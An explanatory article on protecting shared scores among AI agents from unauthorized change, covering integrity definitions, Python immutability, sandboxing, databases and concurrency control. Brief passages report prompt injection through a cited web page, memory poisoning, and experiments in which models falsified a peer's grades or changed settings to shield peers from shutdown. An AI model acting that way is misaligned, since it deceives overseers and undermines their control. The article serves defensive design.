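# Tamper-Resistance of Values Shared Among AI Agents

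## What it means for a shared score to be protected

Data shared by several AI agents is tamper-resistant if some barrier prevents unauthorized changes to its values. An agent here is a program, usually running on a large language model, that chooses its own actions and can read and write data. Shared state is the data that more than one agent reads or writes while working, such as plans, notes, memory entries and scores.

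In most early multi-agent frameworks, each agent kept a private memory and sent messages to the others. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this kept agents from interfering with one another but led to repetition, scattered context and heavy message traffic as teams grew. Developers then moved to shared stores, such as common documents and "blackboards" that every agent can read and post to. The survey lists new problems with these stores, including clutter, agents competing to write the same item, and access control that ignores an agent's role.

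The common store is often a dictionary, a data structure that keeps each value under a name called a key. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) attaches one to every conversation. ADK's documentation page *State* tells developers to expect the dictionary's contents to change during the conversation, and Google Cloud's *State management* lists any key without a prefix as visible to all agents in the session. Agno is another framework, and its *Team Session State* describes a state dictionary that a team leader shares with its members.

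A developer may create shared state without intending to. In one experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store that no one had told them was shared, and within 20 steps they had found and used one another's results.

### What the scores decide

Agents keep scores on one another because they hand work to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for such handovers, in which a delegating agent uses reputation scores to filter candidates for a task and to decide how closely to watch them. An agent with little trust works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation works almost undisturbed. If a score drops suddenly, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels the agent's permissions. A falsely high score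 therefore wins its holder a job and also relaxes the supervision that might have exposed the mistake.

Agents also use scores to decide which results to accept. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates a job to B, and B passes part of it to C. B inspects C's work and sends A a signed report with a line such as "quality score: 0.87", but A never examines C directly.

Other designs feed scores back into the system. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another, and ratings from highly rated agents count for more, so one inflated score can distort others. A scheduler favours agents with high reputation and low cost. In *DART* (2026), each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1. The system updates it after a task and records it in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) for use in the next round of allocation.

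A shared score can determine whether an agent keeps running, not only what work it is assigned. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes test scenarios in which, under company policy, any agent that scores below a threshold (80 in one condition) faces shutdown.

### Grader, Worker and Router

For example, a team might have three agents called Worker, Grader and Router. Worker carries out tasks. Grader scores the results and stores the scores in a Python dictionary, `scores`. Router assigns new tasks, and gives them to Worker only if Worker's score is at least 0.70.

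Grader reviews a batch of Worker's output, finds it mediocre and runs `scores["worker"] = 0.62`. Later, someone changes the entry to 0.91. Router reads the new score and delegates to Worker.

The program raises no error, and the 0.91 would pass a type or range check because Router expects a number between 0 and 1. A dictionary keeps only the latest value under each key, so the 0.62 is gone. Router has no way to distinguish a 0.91 that Grader awarded from one that someone else entered.

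A silent modification is a change to a value that gives later readers no sign that it happened or who made it. Whether a change is silent depends on how it was made as well as on the data structure. In ADK, the approved way to change a session's state adds an entry to the session's history each time. Editing a retrieved session's dictionary directly can set the same key to the same number but adds no entry, and the documentation warns against it because it means "losing auditability".

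### Integrity, and what it leaves out

The score lost its integrity. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an American study of computer security, defines integrity as the assurance that information and programs are "changed only in a specified and authorized manner". A change is authorized if the right agent makes it, so Grader may set Worker's score and Worker may not. The change must also be made in the specified way. If the team's rule is that Grader may raise a score only after marking a new piece of work, Grader breaks the rule by raising one on a whim, even though Grader is authorized to set scores.

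A score can therefore change without losing its integrity. Worker may improve, and a score that nobody could update would soon be useless to Router. The National Research Council gives the example of a bank balance, which should change, but only through approved operations such as withdrawals. It also describes purchasing systems in which different people order, receive and pay for goods, so that no one person can carry a fraud through every step. A team of agents follows the same principle when it forbids Worker to grade itself.

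The same study sets integrity beside two other requirements, confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality is control over who may read a value. It would have done little for Router, because the 0.62 was no secret and whoever wrote 0.91 didn't need to read the old number first. Availability means that authorised users can access the data when they need it. The altered score did damage because it stayed available; if the store had gone offline, Router would have received an error and could have waited.

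Readers most easily confuse integrity with truth. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, distinguishes data integrity, which concerns the constancy of data values, from source integrity, which concerns confidence in those values, and correctness integrity, which concerns the accuracy of the information they represent. Suppose Grader misread the assignment and Worker deserved 0.80. The 0.62 would be wrong from the start, and a perfectly protected dictionary would preserve the error. Or suppose an intruder happened to replace 0.62 with the mark Worker deserved. The score would be accurate, but its integrity would be gone.

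### Stopping a change and revealing one

Official definitions of integrity disagree on whether data loses its integrity when an unauthorised change is detected, which matters a good deal for Router. NIST's *integrity*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects definitions from its own and other bodies' publications. Several require that data not have changed "in an unauthorized manner", while others say "unauthorized and undetected". If a check catches the 0.91 before Router reads it, the score has lost its integrity under the first wording, because someone altered it without permission, but not under the second, because the change was detected. The entry also includes one definition that covers only preventing unauthorised modification and another that covers only the ability to detect changes.

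Tamper-resistance is a barrier that stops an unauthorised change, while tamper-evidence is a check that reveals one after it has happened. If the score is tamper-resistant, the attempt to write 0.91 fails and Router reads 0.62. If it is only tamper-evident, the 0.91 is written, and whoever runs the check learns that the entry is not what Grader wrote. To keep the task away from Worker, someone has to run the check before Router delegates. The team also needs a copy of the 0.62 to restore it, because the check only detects the change.

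The two also rest on different kinds of trust. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach contrast commercial "write only" appliances, whose security depends on the hardware operating correctly, with cryptographic methods that let the keeper of a log prove it has behaved correctly. The appliance's owner has to trust the hardware, whereas an auditor of the cryptographic log can check the keeper's claims, though this helps only if the auditor actually checks them.

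### Four ways to a wrong number

The example does not specify who changed the score or why. Router cannot tell from the number, but the choice of remedy depends on the answer. Shirey makes a related distinction under the heading of corruption, listing deliberate tampering, human error and software error separately, although all three can leave the data in the same condition.

An agent can overwrite a shared score by accident. Suppose a second grading agent gives Worker's translations a fair 0.91 and stores the result under the key `"worker"`, unaware that Grader uses that key for programming. Router then assigns Worker a programming task based on a translation score. Keeping only one score per agent makes such collisions more likely. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) calls a single global score the dominant approach and objects that it treats an agent as equally trustworthy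 at everything.

Accidents also happen when agents write at the same moment. In a small benchmark in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote concurrently to one shared key under a last-write-wins rule, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. The benchmark creates the collisions on purpose, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns 14.7% of the issues it examined in working projects to memory and state management, but that category includes loss of context as well as overwritten and dropped updates, so the figure doesn't isolate overwrites. The remedy for accidents is coordination, such as using separate keys for separate purposes or a version number that makes a late write fail instead of replacing a newer value.

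An agent may also write the wrong number because outside text misled it. Language models take instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can plant commands in material that an agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. A web page that Worker cites might contain an instruction for any reader with access to the scores to record 0.91. If an agent obeys, the store receives a well-formed write from a legitimate member of the team. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy", an old term in computer security for a program that holds valid credentials and is tricked into misusing them.

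Untrusted material can affect an agent even after the agent has finished reading it. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of the field, describes research by Pulipaka and colleagues in which a document causes an assistant to save a fabricated memory that lies dormant and then influences later conversations. Checking credentials doesn't prevent this, because the agent that writes the memory has genuine credentials. It helps to restrict what an agent may write after it has read untrusted material, and to record each value's provenance, meaning who or what produced it and from which inputs.

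An agent may also change the score for its own ends. Worker might want the assignment, or a colleague might want Worker to stay in service. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown without being asked to, in some cases by modifying system settings. Such an agent can follow every convention about keys and versions and still write 0.91, so conventions cannot stop it. Protecting the score from this agent requires either a barrier it cannot get around or a check that depends on a secret key it does not have.

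Finally, Grader may record something false. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked a peer's wrong answers as correct to lift the peer's score above a shutdown threshold. Tomašev and colleagues list the reverse case among their security threats, in which a delegating agent reports failures that never occurred to damage a competitor's reputation. If Grader enters 0.91 for work that merits 0.62, access control allows the write, and a later check confirms that the entry is exactly what Grader wrote. The National Research Council observed in 1991 that technical measures likewise cannot stop human staff from doing what "their job functions entitle them to do". Correcting the score requires a check outside the dictionary, either by a second grader or through a fresh test of Worker's output.

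### Five views on the remedy

The protection a designer recommends depends largely on which of these causes the designer worries about most. Some think cooperating agents have a coordination problem, and that their store needs clear ownership and orderly updates more than it needs defences. Others would deny agents direct access to the value and route every read and write through a separate component that enforces the rules. Advocates of detection accept that some bad writes will get through and want every entry to carry cryptographic proof, so that any change can be noticed. Those who distrust any single keeper would spread the record over several independent parties, so that one dishonest or broken machine cannot rewrite it. And some see the main danger in the grading itself, because a score that nobody has altered may still have been false when Grader wrote it.

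## Why a mutable dictionary gives no protection

All five views respond to the same weakness, and a few lines of Python are enough to reproduce it. This program creates one dictionary and hands it to three agents:

```python
scores = {}

class Agent:
    def __init__(self, board):
        self.board = board

grader, worker, router = Agent(scores), Agent(scores), Agent(scores)

grader.board["worker"] = 0.62
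worker.board["worker"] = 0.91
print(router.board["worker"])    # 0.91
```

When a program passes a dictionary to a function or stores it in an object, Python uses a reference to the dictionary instead of a copy. A reference works roughly like an address in memory. So `grader.board`, `worker.board` and `router.board` are aliases, three names for one object, and a change made through any of them is visible through the others. Developers rely on this because creating an alias takes almost no time or memory, and Router sees a new score as soon as Grader enters it. But Worker has a reference to the same dictionary, so it can write to it just as Grader can.

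The line that stores 0.91 changes only the dictionary entry, which now refers to 0.91 instead of 0.62. The number 0.62 itself stays the same because numbers in Python are immutable, meaning no operation can change them once they exist. When nothing in the program refers to the old number any longer, Python reclaims its memory.

The entry has no field for a writer, a time or a version number. A developer can add these by storing a small record instead of the bare number, such as `{"value": 0.62, "writer": "grader", "version": 3}`. The record helps trace a score that nobody has tampered with, but it gives little protection against tampering, because it sits in the same dictionary and Worker can replace it with `{"value": 0.91, "writer": "grader", "version": 4}`.

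Python can't refuse Worker's write while accepting Grader's, because an assignment doesn't identify which agent's code made it. When a program runs `board["worker"] = 0.91`, Python calls a method of the dictionary and passes it only the key and the new value. Python treats Grader, Worker and Router as ordinary objects in one program, whatever roles the developer gave them. A developer might replace the assignment with a function, `set_score(agent, value, caller)`, but if callers fill in their own names, Worker can pass "grader" as `caller`.

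### Repairs within the language

Python programmers have several ways to prevent accidental changes to data, but none of them stops code in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory) from changing the data deliberately.

The lightest protection is a naming convention. A developer puts the dictionary inside a class and calls it `_scores`, and colleagues understand from the underscore that outside code should leave it alone. Python doesn't enforce this. If the name starts with two underscores, Python changes it, so `__scores` in a class called `Board` becomes `_Board__scores`. This is called name mangling, and it prevents a clash when somebody later extends the class and picks the same name for something else. Code that uses the longer name can still access the dictionary.

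A defensive copy protects the scores better than an alias does. The board keeps the original dictionary and gives each agent a duplicate made with `dict(scores)`. If Router deletes busy agents from its copy while it plans, the rest of the team still has their scores, which would be lost if Router held an alias. But if Grader later lowers a score, Router keeps using the old one until it asks for a new copy. The original also remains in the process's memory, and code that reaches it can change a score that will then appear in every new copy.

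A read-only view avoids the staleness. Python's `MappingProxyType` wraps a dictionary in an object that allows reading and rejects writing:

```python
from types import MappingProxyType

view = MappingProxyType(scores)
view["worker"] = 0.91      # TypeError
scores["worker"] = 0.91    # succeeds
print(view["worker"])      # 0.91
```

This suits Router, which needs to read current scores but should not change them. If a bug in Router assigns to the view, the program stops with an error and the score is unchanged. But the underlying dictionary is still mutable. *PLIERS* (2019), a paper on the design of programming languages, uses the word immutability only for objects whose data nobody can modify through any reference, and contrasts it with restrictions on certain references. `MappingProxyType` restricts only one reference, so anyone who holds a direct reference to the dictionary can still change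 a score, and Router will read the changed score through its view.

Hiding the other references doesn't solve this, because Python lets a running program examine its own objects, including the objects they refer to internally. Debuggers and test tools depend on this ability, called introspection. Stinner and Na (2025) note in *PEP 814*, a proposal to add a frozen dictionary to Python, that code can easily retrieve the original dictionary from a `MappingProxyType`, a read-only wrapper, and then change it.

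Another option is to freeze the individual record. A dataclass is a Python class that mainly holds named fields, and a frozen one raises an error when code assigns to a field:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Score:
    value: float
    writer: str

scores["worker"] = Score(0.62, "grader")
scores["worker"].value = 0.91              # FrozenInstanceError
scores["worker"] = Score(0.91, "grader")   # succeeds
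```

The frozen record keeps the value and its writer together, so a function can't accidentally update the number and leave an outdated name beside it. But the record sits in a mutable dictionary, and the last line replaces the whole record with a new one. Nothing checks the `writer` field, which holds whatever text the record's creator supplied. Code can also bypass the freeze itself. The freeze makes the ordinary method for setting a field raise an error, but Python has lower-level ways to set a field that don't use that method.

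### Freezing the mapping

The natural way to stop entries from being swapped is to freeze the dictionary. Python long had no built-in type for this. Stinner and Na proposed one, `frozendict`, and the Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, accepted it in February 2026. Python's release notes, *What's New in Python 3.15*, list `frozendict` among the biggest changes in that version, which they date to 9 October 2026.

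A `frozendict` lacks the seven methods that change an ordinary dictionary, including those that set, delete and clear entries. Stinner and Na did not make `frozendict` a subclass of `dict`, because code could then have changed it by calling `dict`'s own methods on it, a gap that earlier wrappers might have left open. They considered changing each of those methods to reject frozen dictionaries, but this could have slowed down ordinary ones, and developers might have missed a method.

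The new type is useful in a team of agents. Suppose Router checks and approves a plan, then carries it out. If the plan is a mutable dictionary, another agent can change it between the check and the execution. If the plan is frozen and Router keeps its own reference to it, the plan stays as it was when Router checked it, at least at the top level. *PLIERS* mentions that Oracle's and Microsoft's programming guidelines recommend immutable data for security. One weakness that such data removes is the gap between checking a value and using it.

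The freeze is shallow, however. It fixes which object each key leads to and leaves those objects as they were:

```python
scores = frozendict(worker={"accuracy": 0.62, "style": 0.70})
scores["worker"] = 0.91                # TypeError
scores["worker"]["accuracy"] = 0.91    # succeeds
```

In its acceptance notice for *PEP 814*, the Python Steering Council called `frozendict` "only shallowly immutable" and asked for more modest claims about its safety in multithreaded programs, since one thread can still modify a mutable value inside a `frozendict` while another reads it. A developer can catch many such cases by computing the `frozendict`'s hash, a number that Python derives from its contents, because the calculation fails if any value is a list or an ordinary dictionary. The test can miss objects of classes the developer wrote, which are often both hashable and mutable.

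The second gap concerns names. Stinner and Na point out that a program can always bind a variable to a new, modified `frozendict`. If the agents look up the scores as an attribute of a shared object, this is enough:

```python
team.scores = frozendict(worker=0.62)
team.scores = frozendict(worker=0.91)    # new object, old name
```

Neither object ever changed, so Router still reads 0.62 if it kept its own reference to the first mapping. If it looks up `team.scores` each time, it reads 0.91 and is misled. Where the name is stored also matters, because a variable inside one of Worker's functions is local to Worker, whereas all agents that can reach a shared object share its attributes. Java has the opposite gap. Its keyword `final` stops a program from pointing a variable at a different object but still lets the object itself change, and *PLIERS* gives an example that compiles without error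 despite an assignment.

Router can't keep using the first mapping forever, because scores have to change when Worker improves. The program therefore needs a mutable variable that records which mapping is the latest. Freezing the scores moves the weak point from the entries to that variable. This helps somewhat, because the team has only one location to guard and old mappings remain intact for as long as somebody keeps them. But code that could previously write to an entry can usually write to the variable too.

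A more ambitious proposal, *PEP 795*, would also protect the nested values. It describes a function, `freeze`, that makes an object immutable along with every object reachable from it, even when the objects refer to one another in a circle. After `freeze(scores)`, the assignment to `scores["worker"]["accuracy"]` would fail too. In the *PEP 795* discussion, its developers say they mainly want to share data between sub-interpreters, which are separate Python interpreters inside one process. A program normally has to copy data to send it from one sub-interpreter to another, but it could skip the copying if the data were guaranteed never to change.

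The discussion of a later draft, *PEP 795 revamped*, shows that a deep freeze works only if a lot of other code supports it. One reader noted that a program can freeze an object only if the types of all the objects reachable from it allow freezing, and some of those types come from libraries whose maintainers may be slow to adapt. Another found that, in the draft's example, a tuple of named records could count as frozen while the records' class could still be changed. The proposal's defenders agreed that a program has to freeze the class as well. A third objection concerned functions written in C, which much of Python's core and many libraries use. These functions have to check that an object isn't frozen before they write to it, and one check at the start is not enough because another thread may freeze the object partway through. The critic's corrected version of a short method had three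 checks. A C library that left them out could presumably go on writing to a frozen object.

EuroPython's *Immutability* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 16 July, describes a prototype built on Python 3.15 and a proposal that is "not yet accepted". If Python adopts it, a developer will be able to give Router a whole plan, including nested lists, that ordinary assignment cannot change. Code will still be able to rebind the names that lead to the plan, and a frozen score will still carry no proof of who created it. Both proposals describe their benefit as protection from "unintended" modifications, which covers accidents but not an agent that deliberately changes its score to 0.91.

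### An attempt to confine code inside Python

Victor Stinner, one of the two developers behind `frozendict`, once wanted a frozen dictionary to help secure a sandbox, an enclosure in which a program can run code it doesn't trust. A frozen dictionary cannot serve that purpose. An earlier proposal, PEP 416, would have added one in 2012 as a step towards his sandbox, pysandbox, which he hoped to build into CPython, the standard version of Python. Python's developers rejected PEP 416, and by late 2013 Stinner had abandoned pysandbox too, for reasons he explained in a message to them.

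*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) traces the idea to a developer named Tav, who in 2010 wrote a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code. Tav challenged Python's core developers to break it, and they quickly did. Stinner thought the approach deserved more work, added further protections and released the first version of pysandbox in June 2010. A chat bot on a French Python channel used it to run code that visitors typed in, and most of the visitors were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

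The first escape came three months later, through the dictionary where Python keeps its built-in functions. Code inside the sandbox could modify this dictionary and so alter the functions the sandbox depended on. Stinner blocked ordinary operations such as deleting a key. He would have preferred a protected type of his own, but CPython required a real dictionary there. Just after the fix, someone found another method that changed the same dictionary, and he blocked that too. More vulnerabilities followed seven months later.

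In autumn 2013, participants in a security competition attacked pysandbox and found two more holes within a day. One let them use an error message to read a file from the disk line by line. The other let them use the debugging information Python keeps about an error to reach data in the trusted part of the program. Stinner fixed both but concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design", because functions that seemed unrelated to files or secrets kept turning out to give access to them.

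Stinner argued that too much code had to be free of mistakes. A security barrier should be small enough to audit closely, but for a sandbox inside CPython, the barrier is the whole core of the language. He counted more than 126,000 lines of C in just two of its directories, and a single bug anywhere in that code can be enough to break the sandbox. He also complained that the protections had made Python almost unusable. Programs in the sandbox couldn't delete a dictionary key, and he judged the sandbox unfit for anything more complex than simple arithmetic.

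This is one developer's account of one project, and Python has changed a good deal since 2013. Pysandbox also had a harder job than guarding a score, since it had to keep code away from the computer's files as well. But keeping Worker's code away from `scores` inside one interpreter requires the same separation between trusted and untrusted objects that pysandbox tried to create, and an ordinary agent program starts without any of Stinner's restrictions. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Python's creator, Van Rossum (2013), wrote that "Negative results are also results" and thanked Stinner for having the courage to declare defeat.

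Stinner later wrote to the other developers that he had given up on sandboxing Python. When he and Na revived `frozendict` twelve years later, they stated in the proposal that a sandbox was no longer the motive.

### Agents that act only through tools

Stinner's attackers could run arbitrary Python. Some agents can too, because their developers let them write code and execute it inside the program that holds the shared state. Everything above applies to these agents, and a developer should assume that such agents can reach any value in the process.

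Many agents have no such freedom. The language model behind them produces text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the surrounding program runs the matching function. Worker might have one tool that submits a piece of work and another that reads a score. When it reads its score, it receives only the characters "0.62". It has no reference to the dictionary, so it has nothing to introspect, and changing the characters doesn't change the dictionary. If no tool writes scores, Worker can't write 0.91, whether it wants the assignment for itself or has just read a malicious web page. It can still use the text it submits to try to persuade Grader to give it a higher score.

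For tool-calling agents, then, the list of tools decides which values are open to change. A developer can give the protection away with a single convenient function:

```python
def update_state(key, value):
    scores[key] = value
```

An agent with the `update_state` tool can set any key to any value, which is all that an alias to the dictionary would allow. The tool is also easier to exploit, because an attacker can use an alias only through an agent that executes code, whereas `update_state` works through any agent that can be persuaded to name a key and a number. One sentence in a document may be enough to persuade it. A developer might add the tool just to let agents save their notes.

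A tool can also have broader write access than its name suggests. Suppose a tool called `save_notes` merges notes into the shared state with `state.update(notes)`, and the same dictionary holds the scores. If Worker saves a note under the key "worker", even by accident, the note replaces the score stored under that key. Keeping notes and scores in separate dictionaries prevents this, as does limiting the tool to one fixed key.

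Whether an agent is tool-calling or code-running depends on where code runs, which the agent's description may not reveal. A tool that executes Python in the same process as the dictionary turns a tool-calling agent into a code-running one, while the same tool in an isolated process leaves the dictionary out of reach. If the program saves its state to disk and loads it again later, an agent with a tool that can edit the file can also change the score before the program reloads it.

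ADK and Agno both provide a shared dictionary. If a developer stores `scores` in it, whether Worker can overwrite them depends on which tools Worker has and what their code does. ADK's session history makes a write easier to notice but doesn't stop it from taking effect. If a tool sets the score to 0.91 by the approved route, Router reads 0.91, and the history helps only if someone checks it.

### Moving the scores out of the process

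Stinner advised putting the boundary around the entire Python process and enforcing it from outside Python. He pointed to projects that use seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a process can ask the operating system to do. In his last redesign of pysandbox, he had begun to run untrusted code in a separate process.

An operating system gives each process its own memory, so an object in one process is not an alias for an object in another. If the scores are kept in a separate process, Worker's code can use introspection to find only what that process has sent. To send an object, the program has to convert it into a series of bytes, from which the receiver builds a new object. Stinner counted this among the drawbacks of his redesign because it made sharing trusted objects with the sandbox very hard. For Router it is a benefit, since the receiver always gets a copy.

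A boundary still needs rules about what may cross it. *Reviving restricted mode?* (Coghlan, 2014) described two sandboxes that deny everything by default. One belongs to PyPy, an alternative version of Python, and passes every request for system resources through a host program in a separate process. The other came with Fedora Linux and required its user to grant access to outside resources selectively. Stinner had heard that PyPy's policy was very hard to write and suspected that the complexity had just moved into the policy, though he admitted he had never examined that sandbox. If he was right, the complexity at least ended up in a document that a person can read from start to finish, unlike CPython's core.

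Teams often reach for a database instead, which likewise runs outside the agents' process and adds a login. The login identifies whoever holds the password. If the developer puts one password in the program's settings and all three agents use it, Worker can send this command:

```sql
UPDATE scores SET value = 0.91 WHERE agent = 'worker';
```

The database accepts the change, because the same account writes Grader's scores. A plain table keeps only the current value, so the 0.62 disappears just as it did from the dictionary. If the database keeps a log of commands, the log records the change under the team's account, and an investigator learns only that one of three agents made it.

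Separate accounts let the database treat Worker differently from Grader, provided that each agent can use only its own. If Worker can run code in a process whose settings contain all three passwords, it can read Grader's password as easily as it could read the scores. Worker's code therefore has to run in a process that never receives Grader's password. If Worker acts only through tools, the surrounding program can hold all the passwords, as long as it picks the account based on which agent made the call, not on a name the agent supplied.

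## The view that cooperating agents need coordination, not defence

Separate processes and passwords make sense if Worker might try to raise its own score, but many developers would see no reason for it to do so. Grader, Worker and Router belong to one owner, who wrote their instructions, chose their tools and gave them one job to finish. A false score wouldn't help any of them finish it, and an owner who distrusted Worker could replace it. On this view, a team of agents is like an ordinary program with several parts running at once. Programmers rarely defend such parts against one another, but they do try to prevent accidental interference.

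Accidents are common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that many failures blamed on poor communication are concurrency faults, errors that arise when several agents read and write the same data at overlapping times. They cite one benchmark in which 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting answers too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. But they attributed these failures to concurrency themselves, and an agent can also submit too early because it judged badly. The percentages count failed tasks, not corrupted values, so they can't show that accidents corrupt more scores than tampering does.

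Defences can also do harm. A permission check can refuse a legitimate write, and if Grader's password expires, Router goes on using an old score. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, models failed 58% to 72% of closing actions when a task involved competing locks, permission boundaries or expiring holds. That range covers locks as well as permissions, so some of the failures come from coordination. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested the parts of a shared memory for debating agents, including a trust gate on writes. The gate made no difference at first, and it made results worse once contradictory entries could reach the agents.

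### A lost update

Suppose the team gains a second reviewer, Auditor. Grader reads Worker's score of 0.62 and decides to add 0.05 for a good batch. Auditor reads the same 0.62 and decides to subtract 0.10 for a missed requirement. The score should end at 0.57, whichever reviewer goes first. But each calculates a new total from the number it read:

| Step | Grader | Auditor | Score in the dictionary |
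|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0.62 | | 0.62 |
| 2 | | reads 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | writes 0.67 | | 0.67 |
| 4 | | writes 0.52 | 0.52 |

Grader's bonus is lost. If Auditor writes first, the score ends at 0.67 and the penalty is lost instead. This is called a lost update, and it happens without either reviewer making a mistake or receiving an error. A score of 0.67 is below the 0.70 that Router requires, but another bonus of 0.05 would raise it to 0.72. Router would then give Worker jobs that the correct score of 0.62 would have ruled out.

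Agents can overwrite each other's work even when they change different things. *Race Conditions in Concurrent Agent Systems*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of three agents updating a customer's account. One changes the account's status, another its fees and the third its compliance flag. Each writes back the whole record, including its old copy of the other two fields, so only the last agent's change survives.

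Language models make such collisions more likely because an agent may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a score and writing a new one, whereas a tool call takes milliseconds. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each pair of agents has an independent 1% chance of colliding during a job, a team of four has about a 6% chance of at least one collision, and a team of twenty has about an 85% chance.

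The slides for the ICML talk, also titled *Position*, list the lost update as one of four hazards. In a stale read, an agent acts on data that has since changed. For example, one agent reads a file of Python functions and starts writing code that calls `f_A`, while another renames the function `func_A`, so the new code fails when it runs. A stale correction occurs when one agent broadcasts a plan and another sends a correction, but a third starts work before the correction arrives. The fourth hazard, action-message desynchronization, affects agents that talk while acting in a shared world such as a video game. An agent acts on a message about the world after someone else's action has made the message untrue.

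### Locks and version numbers

A lock lets only one agent use a value at a time. Grader takes the lock, reads 0.62, writes 0.67 and releases the lock. Auditor has to wait, then reads 0.67 and writes 0.57.

The trouble is that everyone else waits while the agent holding the lock thinks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave its agents a common coordination file with locks and found that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some agents failed while holding a lock, and others updated the file without taking one. In a later account, Cursor added that agents forgot to release locks and that more prompting didn't help. These agents had no evident reason to cheat. They were just bad at following the procedure, which suggests that the surrounding program should handle the locking:

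```python
def adjust_score(agent, change):
    with lock:
        scores[agent] += change
```

Grader now submits +0.05 instead of a new total, and the program holds the lock only while it does the addition. This works because Grader's bonus doesn't depend on the current score. If a reviewer has to see the score before choosing a new one, the program needs another way to detect that the score has changed in the meantime.

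A version number does this. The program stores a counter beside each score, and an agent that wants to write must name the version it read:

```python
def set_score(agent, value, expected_version):
    with lock:
        current = scores[agent]
        if current["version"] != expected_version:
            return "conflict", current
        scores[agent] = {"value": value,
                         "version": expected_version + 1}
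        return "ok", scores[agent]
```

Programmers call this compare-and-swap. Suppose both reviewers read 0.62 at version 3. Grader writes 0.67, and the version becomes 4. Auditor submits 0.52 with version 3, and the function returns a conflict and the current record. Auditor recalculates from 0.67 and submits 0.57 with version 4, which succeeds. This check prevents a fault defined in *S-Bus*, in which two agents read the same version and both commit changes based on it, the second without rereading after the first commit.

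Retrying adds little overhead when the work is a subtraction but a lot when an agent has spent ten minutes on a plan. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead on ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from the administration of a live computer cluster. They built the second task in each pair to conflict with the first and ran each pair ten times under each method. A run passed if its result matched what the two agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

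Agents without coordination passed only 13% of the trials. The researchers chose tasks in which the agents' work would conflict, so this rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams fail. Locking and optimistic control both raised correctness sharply but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. With locks, agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for something the other held, and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns. Optimistic control checks for conflicts and restarts an agent when it finds one. It was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), because each restart discarded finished work.

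Lyu and colleagues propose notifying agents instead. Their system fixes an order among the agents at the start and notifies an agent when one earlier in the order changes something it has read. The notified agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. This ran 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, but correctness was about 5% lower because notified agents sometimes misjudged whether a change concerned them.

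### One writer per key, or a rule for merging

A team can avoid overwrites by giving each key a single writer. Grader records +0.05 under `grader:worker`, Auditor records −0.10 under `auditor:worker`, and Router adds both to the starting score of 0.62. Neither reviewer writes to the other's key, so they don't need locks.

This rule doesn't prevent stale reads. In one of the cluster tasks that Lyu and colleagues ran, agent A had to repair services running a faulty software image, while agent B had to create a test copy of one of those services. A listed the services to fix before B's copy existed, and B read the faulty image before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy kept the faulty image. The agents never wrote to the same object, and the researchers concluded that the bug was in reads, whereas partitioning constrains writes.

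Another option is to let several agents write to one key and tell the program how to combine what they write. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, runs agents as nodes in a graph and calls such a rule a reducer. This one adds numbers:

```python
import operator
from typing import Annotated, TypedDict

class State(TypedDict):
    worker_score: Annotated[float, operator.add]

def grader(state):
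    return {"worker_score": 0.05}

def auditor(state):
    return {"worker_score": -0.10}
```

If the score starts at 0.62 and both nodes run in the same step, it ends at 0.57 in either order. Every writer must return the change to the score, though. A reviewer that returned the new total, 0.57, would push the score to 1.19.

According to LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE*, LangGraph raises an error when two nodes write the same key in one step and the key has no reducer. The post on tianpan.co claims that LangGraph silently keeps the last write instead, but LangChain's own documentation is the better authority. The error is useful because it alerts developers to a conflict that would otherwise lose an update.

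Reducers suit totals and lists, where order matters little or not at all. They can't resolve a disagreement between two agents over whether a job is "active" or "completed". They can also hide a disagreement that somebody ought to examine. If Grader awards 0.62 and Auditor 0.90, the average of 0.76 clears Router's threshold and hides that one reviewer thinks the work is poor. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, agents answered more accurately when they saw conflicting memory entries than when the entries were reduced to one.

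### Orderly writes that still mislead

A second set of accidents involves no collision. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Position*, studies agents that serve several users from one shared memory. In its opening example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the explanation. When another user later asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of 0.

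The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could complete without the convention, and ran every pair three times. The convention spoiled 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace and 60% and 71% in two sets of hospital records. In one Slack case, the agent learned from one user that the channel #general was for official announcements. When another user asked it to post a survey in the busiest channel, it chose #random instead of #general, which halved the survey's audience.

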